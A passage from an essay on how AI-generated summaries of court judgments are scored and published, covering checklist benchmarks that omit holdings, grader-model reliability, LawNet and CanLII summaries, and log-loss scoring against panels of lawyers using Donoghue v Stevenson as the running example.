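The published figure is 55.4, since *r* varies between cases. The models' main weakness was leaving things out. Gemini's precision on the checklist was 66.6 but its recall was 55.3, and it missed almost everything about settlements. When models read each lawsuit in pieces and updated the checklist as they went, recall rose by an average of 28 points over the five best models' summaries. These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

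The checklist has no item for a holding or ratio. "Court Rulings" covers how the judge decided motions, such as a request to dismiss the case, and "Appeals" covers who appealed and what happened. These items suit a description of a lawsuit, but a summary could get full marks on the checklist without stating any rule that a later court must follow. A false statement about the rule would lower its score only in the part for other facts, which makes up about a tenth of the content score.

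Adding a "holding" item would not be enough, because the score would not show whether a lawyer relying on the summary would claim too much or too little. Suppose the reference gives Lord Atkin's rule about manufacturers. When the grader compares single values, it would probably give half a mark to a model that gives the neighbour principle, because that broader rule contains the reference. It would probably also give half a mark to a model that gives Lord Macmillan's rule about food and drink, because the reference contains that narrower rule.

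The comparison is also hard to automate. Dou and colleagues had people compare 50 pairs of single values, and five grading models matched the majority answer between 57% and 74% of the time. The people agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.57.

Agreement between grading models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two models can share a mistake. Ruan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o as their grader partly because it agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash (kappa of 0.81 on the lawsuit summaries). Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *BRIEFME*, had a model grade headings in lawyers' written arguments and recruited experts to check it. The experts often disagreed with one another, and some gave such generic reasons that the researchers suspected they had used AI. One of the researchers, who had a relevant background, reviewed all the ratings instead and found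 the model more reliable than the experts. That may be the right way to deal with careless raters, but if lawyers disagreed about a holding, using one model's grades in place of theirs would hide disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

### Summaries that lawyers already use

The Singapore Academy of Law runs LawNet, a research service that nearly all the country's lawyers subscribe to. It offers 15,454 AI summaries of judgments that the official law reports left out. The summaries follow the structure of the official headnotes, with catchwords, facts and holdings, so the model has to select which statements to present as holdings.

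IMDA, the government agency that built the model with the academy, says developers trained it on LawNet's own content, including the official reports (IMDA, 2024). In GovInsider's *From hours to minutes*, IMDA's Janet Chiew says lawyers then marked the model's responses, and developers trained it to give the kind of response the lawyers favoured. Each lawyer's idea of a holding could therefore influence the model without anyone writing it down.

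LawNet publishes a summary only if its fact score, an automatic measure of consistency with the judgment, is above 90%. It also highlights paragraphs that the judgment may not support well, flags names and terms that don't appear in the judgment, and links each paragraph of the summary to matching passages. If the fact score is the share of supported statements, a summary with 40 statements could include three unsupported ones and still qualify. The landlord summary could pass all these checks.

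*New AI service to help lawyers go through 15,000 judgments* (Chia, 2024) reports that justices' law clerks, who assist the judges and know the cases, reviewed close to 350 summaries, and that developers used their corrections to improve the model. A clerk could notice a dictum in the "holdings" part of a summary, but the clerks reviewed only about 2% of the collection. Clerks still write the headnotes for cases that go into the official reports.

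In Canada, the free legal database CanLII has a much larger collection of AI summaries. *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections*, an article by Lexum, which builds the summaries, reports that recent projects added more than 950,000 summaries of cases and legislation. The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026) lists the parts of a case summary as facts, procedural history, issues, decisions and rationale. CanLII marks each summary as AI-generated and links it to the source.

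These headings avoid the word "holding". A summary can give the court's answer to each issue under "decisions" and its reasons under "rationale" without claiming that either binds. Readers may still assume that the rationale is the binding reasoning.

Sobowale (2023) reported in *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands* that Lexum's AI summaries had a 90% accuracy rate at an early stage, and that the model sometimes mixed up or ignored issues in cases that had several. Lexum has since rewritten its prompts and adopted newer models. In a December 2025 study by a market research firm, users valued the summaries mainly for deciding quickly whether a document was worth reading. The study is good evidence that the summaries are useful, but it does not show how often they state the law correctly.

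### A label and a scoring rule for each view

The table shows what a developer would need in order to train and score a model on each view of what binds.

| What binds | Label | Training signal | Scoring rule | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule the court states | The majority's own statement of the rule | Passages that lawyers mark, or the "Held" part of a syllabus | Give credit for the same rule, no wider and no narrower | Mistakes a confident aside for the rule, and has nothing to mark if the court states none |
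| What the result required | Each proposition the result depended on, plus the test used | Lawyers' answers after reversing each proposition, or short invented opinions with known answers | Give credit for "held" only if reversing the proposition changes the result | Calls both of two independent grounds dicta |
| What later courts make of the case | A dated account of how courts have read it | Parentheticals, cited paragraphs and overrulings | Compare with readings up to the same date | Has no label for a new case, and copies judges' loose use of "holding" |
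| How the court ranked the reasons | The factors on each side, the winner and the winning reason | Lawyers' records of the factors in each case | Ask which new disputes the case controls | Changes with the choice of factors |
| Any of several defensible holdings | Each reading that lawyers defend, with its share of support | Independent answers from several lawyers | Compare the model's probabilities with the shares | Counts a common mistake as a defensible reading |

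Asking about new disputes can work for every row, as long as the developer has decided what counts as the right answer. A developer could give one group of lawyers the opinion in *Donoghue* and another group only the model's summary, then ask both whether the case covers soap, underwear or a badly repaired van. If the second group gives different answers, the summary has lost or added something that matters. The Scottish headnote would fail this test on the soap question. The test takes longer than computing a ROUGE score, but it measures what a lawyer would do with the summary.

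### Ten lawyers and two forecasts

Suppose ten lawyers independently read an opinion and write down its holding. Six give a narrow rule, three give a broad rule, and one thinks the case binds only as to its result. Two models each estimate how likely a lawyer is to give each answer. Model X assigns 0.98 to the narrow rule and 0.01 to each of the other two answers. Model Y assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which matches the panel's split.

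If the developer uses the majority's answer as the label and marks each model right or wrong, both models count as right because both rank the narrow rule first. This score cannot distinguish a model whose output reflects the disagreement from one whose output does not.

Log loss, which Valvoda and colleagues averaged to get their cross-entropy figures, penalises a confident mistake heavily. Averaged over the ten lawyers, it is

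*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of lawyers who gave answer *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave it. For the two models,

- *L*(X) = −(0.6 ln 0.98 + 0.3 ln 0.01 + 0.1 ln 0.01) ≈ 1.85 nats
- *L*(Y) = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Lower is better. No forecast can beat 0.90 with this panel, because the average log loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the shares.

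Changing the scoring rule without changing the label makes matters worse.

| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, right or wrong | Right | Right |
| Majority label, log loss | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| All ten answers, average log loss | 1.85 | 0.90 |

X easily beats Y on log loss against the majority label. Developers usually train language models by reducing log loss on one answer per question, so a model trained on majority labels learns to be as overconfident as X. Keeping all ten answers as separate training examples would push the model towards Y.

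A summary does not normally come with probabilities for each reading of the holding, but a developer can ask the model for them separately, or have it summarise the same case a hundred times and count how often each reading appears. Either way, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same reading. "Goods" and "products" probably count as the same, but "products" and "food and drink" do not.

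A panel of ten lawyers is also small. If 60% of all lawyers favoured the narrow rule, exactly six of the ten would choose it only about a quarter of the time, and five or fewer would choose it more than a third of the time. A single case therefore shows little about how well a model's probabilities match lawyers' views, so a developer would have to average over many cases.

If ten lawyers each spent an hour per judgment, they would need about 155,000 hours in total for LawNet's 15,454 summaries, or 77 years of full-time work for one person. The 350 judgments the clerks reviewed would take 3,500 hours, or less than two years. A developer could reasonably pay for panels on a test set, but not for every case in a training set.

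### Choosing what a summary should claim

The simplest option is to choose one test for each jurisdiction and print its name next to the answer. Readers can check a label such as "holding, on the Ninth Circuit's test" or "holding, if necessary to the result". This suits a trial judge, who has to apply the higher court's test. It works best where a court has announced a test and the opinion has one author and one argument. It would settle less in *Donoghue*, where the speeches differ. The developer must also choose what the test's terms mean, since Tyler found four meanings of "necessary" in recent Supreme Court opinions.

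Letting a summary list several holdings avoids forcing a choice between defensible readings. But it also lets a model hedge easily, since a summary that lists six rules is more likely to include the right one. The scoring would therefore have to penalise readings that no lawyer on the panel defended, as log loss does when a model assigns them probability.

A model can also abstain. In the CaseHOLD tests with missing answers, models often chose a holding when they should not have, so it is worth training them to abstain. But if a model states no holding because lawyers dispute its exact scope, it omits what they agree on. Every serious reading of *Donoghue* covers the mouse in the milk bottle. A good summary would include that much and leave open only the disputed part, such as whether the case covers an ointment.

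Attributed statements report who wrote what and leave the reader to decide what binds. For *Donoghue*, a summary might read:

*The House of Lords allowed the claim to go to trial by three votes to two. Lord Atkin said that a manufacturer owes the consumer reasonable care where nobody can reasonably inspect the product on the way, and offered a wider principle about neighbours as the idea behind such duties. Lord Macmillan put the duty in terms of food and drink. By 1941 English courts had applied the case to careless repairers.*

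An entailment check against the speeches could test the first three sentences, and a check against later cases could test the last. The summary would also fit the roughly 100-word length ICLR uses for its AI summaries of unreported judgments. But someone still has to choose which statements to include, and readers may assume that the first rule they see is the binding one. The "Later courts read it as" sentence also becomes out of date unless the publisher keeps checking new cases.

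Attribution seems the best default because it turns most of the summary into claims that existing methods can check. A publisher could add a stipulated holding where the test gives a clear answer, and have panels of lawyers review a sample of cases to find out how often that happens.

One objection to the panels is that a spread of opinion is not law. A judge deciding whether *Donoghue* covers a repairer cannot rule that it does with probability 0.3. Lawyers can also share a mistake, as they did in believing that a trial had found no snail, and a majority on a panel would not make such a belief true.

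The shares of lawyers choosing each reading only estimate how lawyers would answer, so a model that predicts them perfectly may still be wrong about the law. The shares are useful for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a summary can safely state one reading without qualification. To reduce plain mistakes, the developer could show the lawyers one another's reasons and let them revise their answers. Keeping both the original and revised answers would show how much of the disagreement came from oversights and how much remained after revision.

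The other objection is that users need an answer. A lawyer with a filing due tomorrow has to write one sentence about the case, and someone without a lawyer may never read the opinion. CanLII's users include journalists, students and people representing themselves. Lexum's *From AI Summaries to AI Enrichments* describes even shorter summaries, two or three sentences long, that appear in search results. Summaries that short leave little room for rival readings.

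The result and the question the court decided may be enough for users deciding whether to read a case. Someone with a claim needs to know how the case applies to it. A model can often answer that without settling the holding, because the defensible readings agree about most claims. When they disagree, as they do about the ointment, a confident answer would mislead the person who most needs to know that the other side has an argument.
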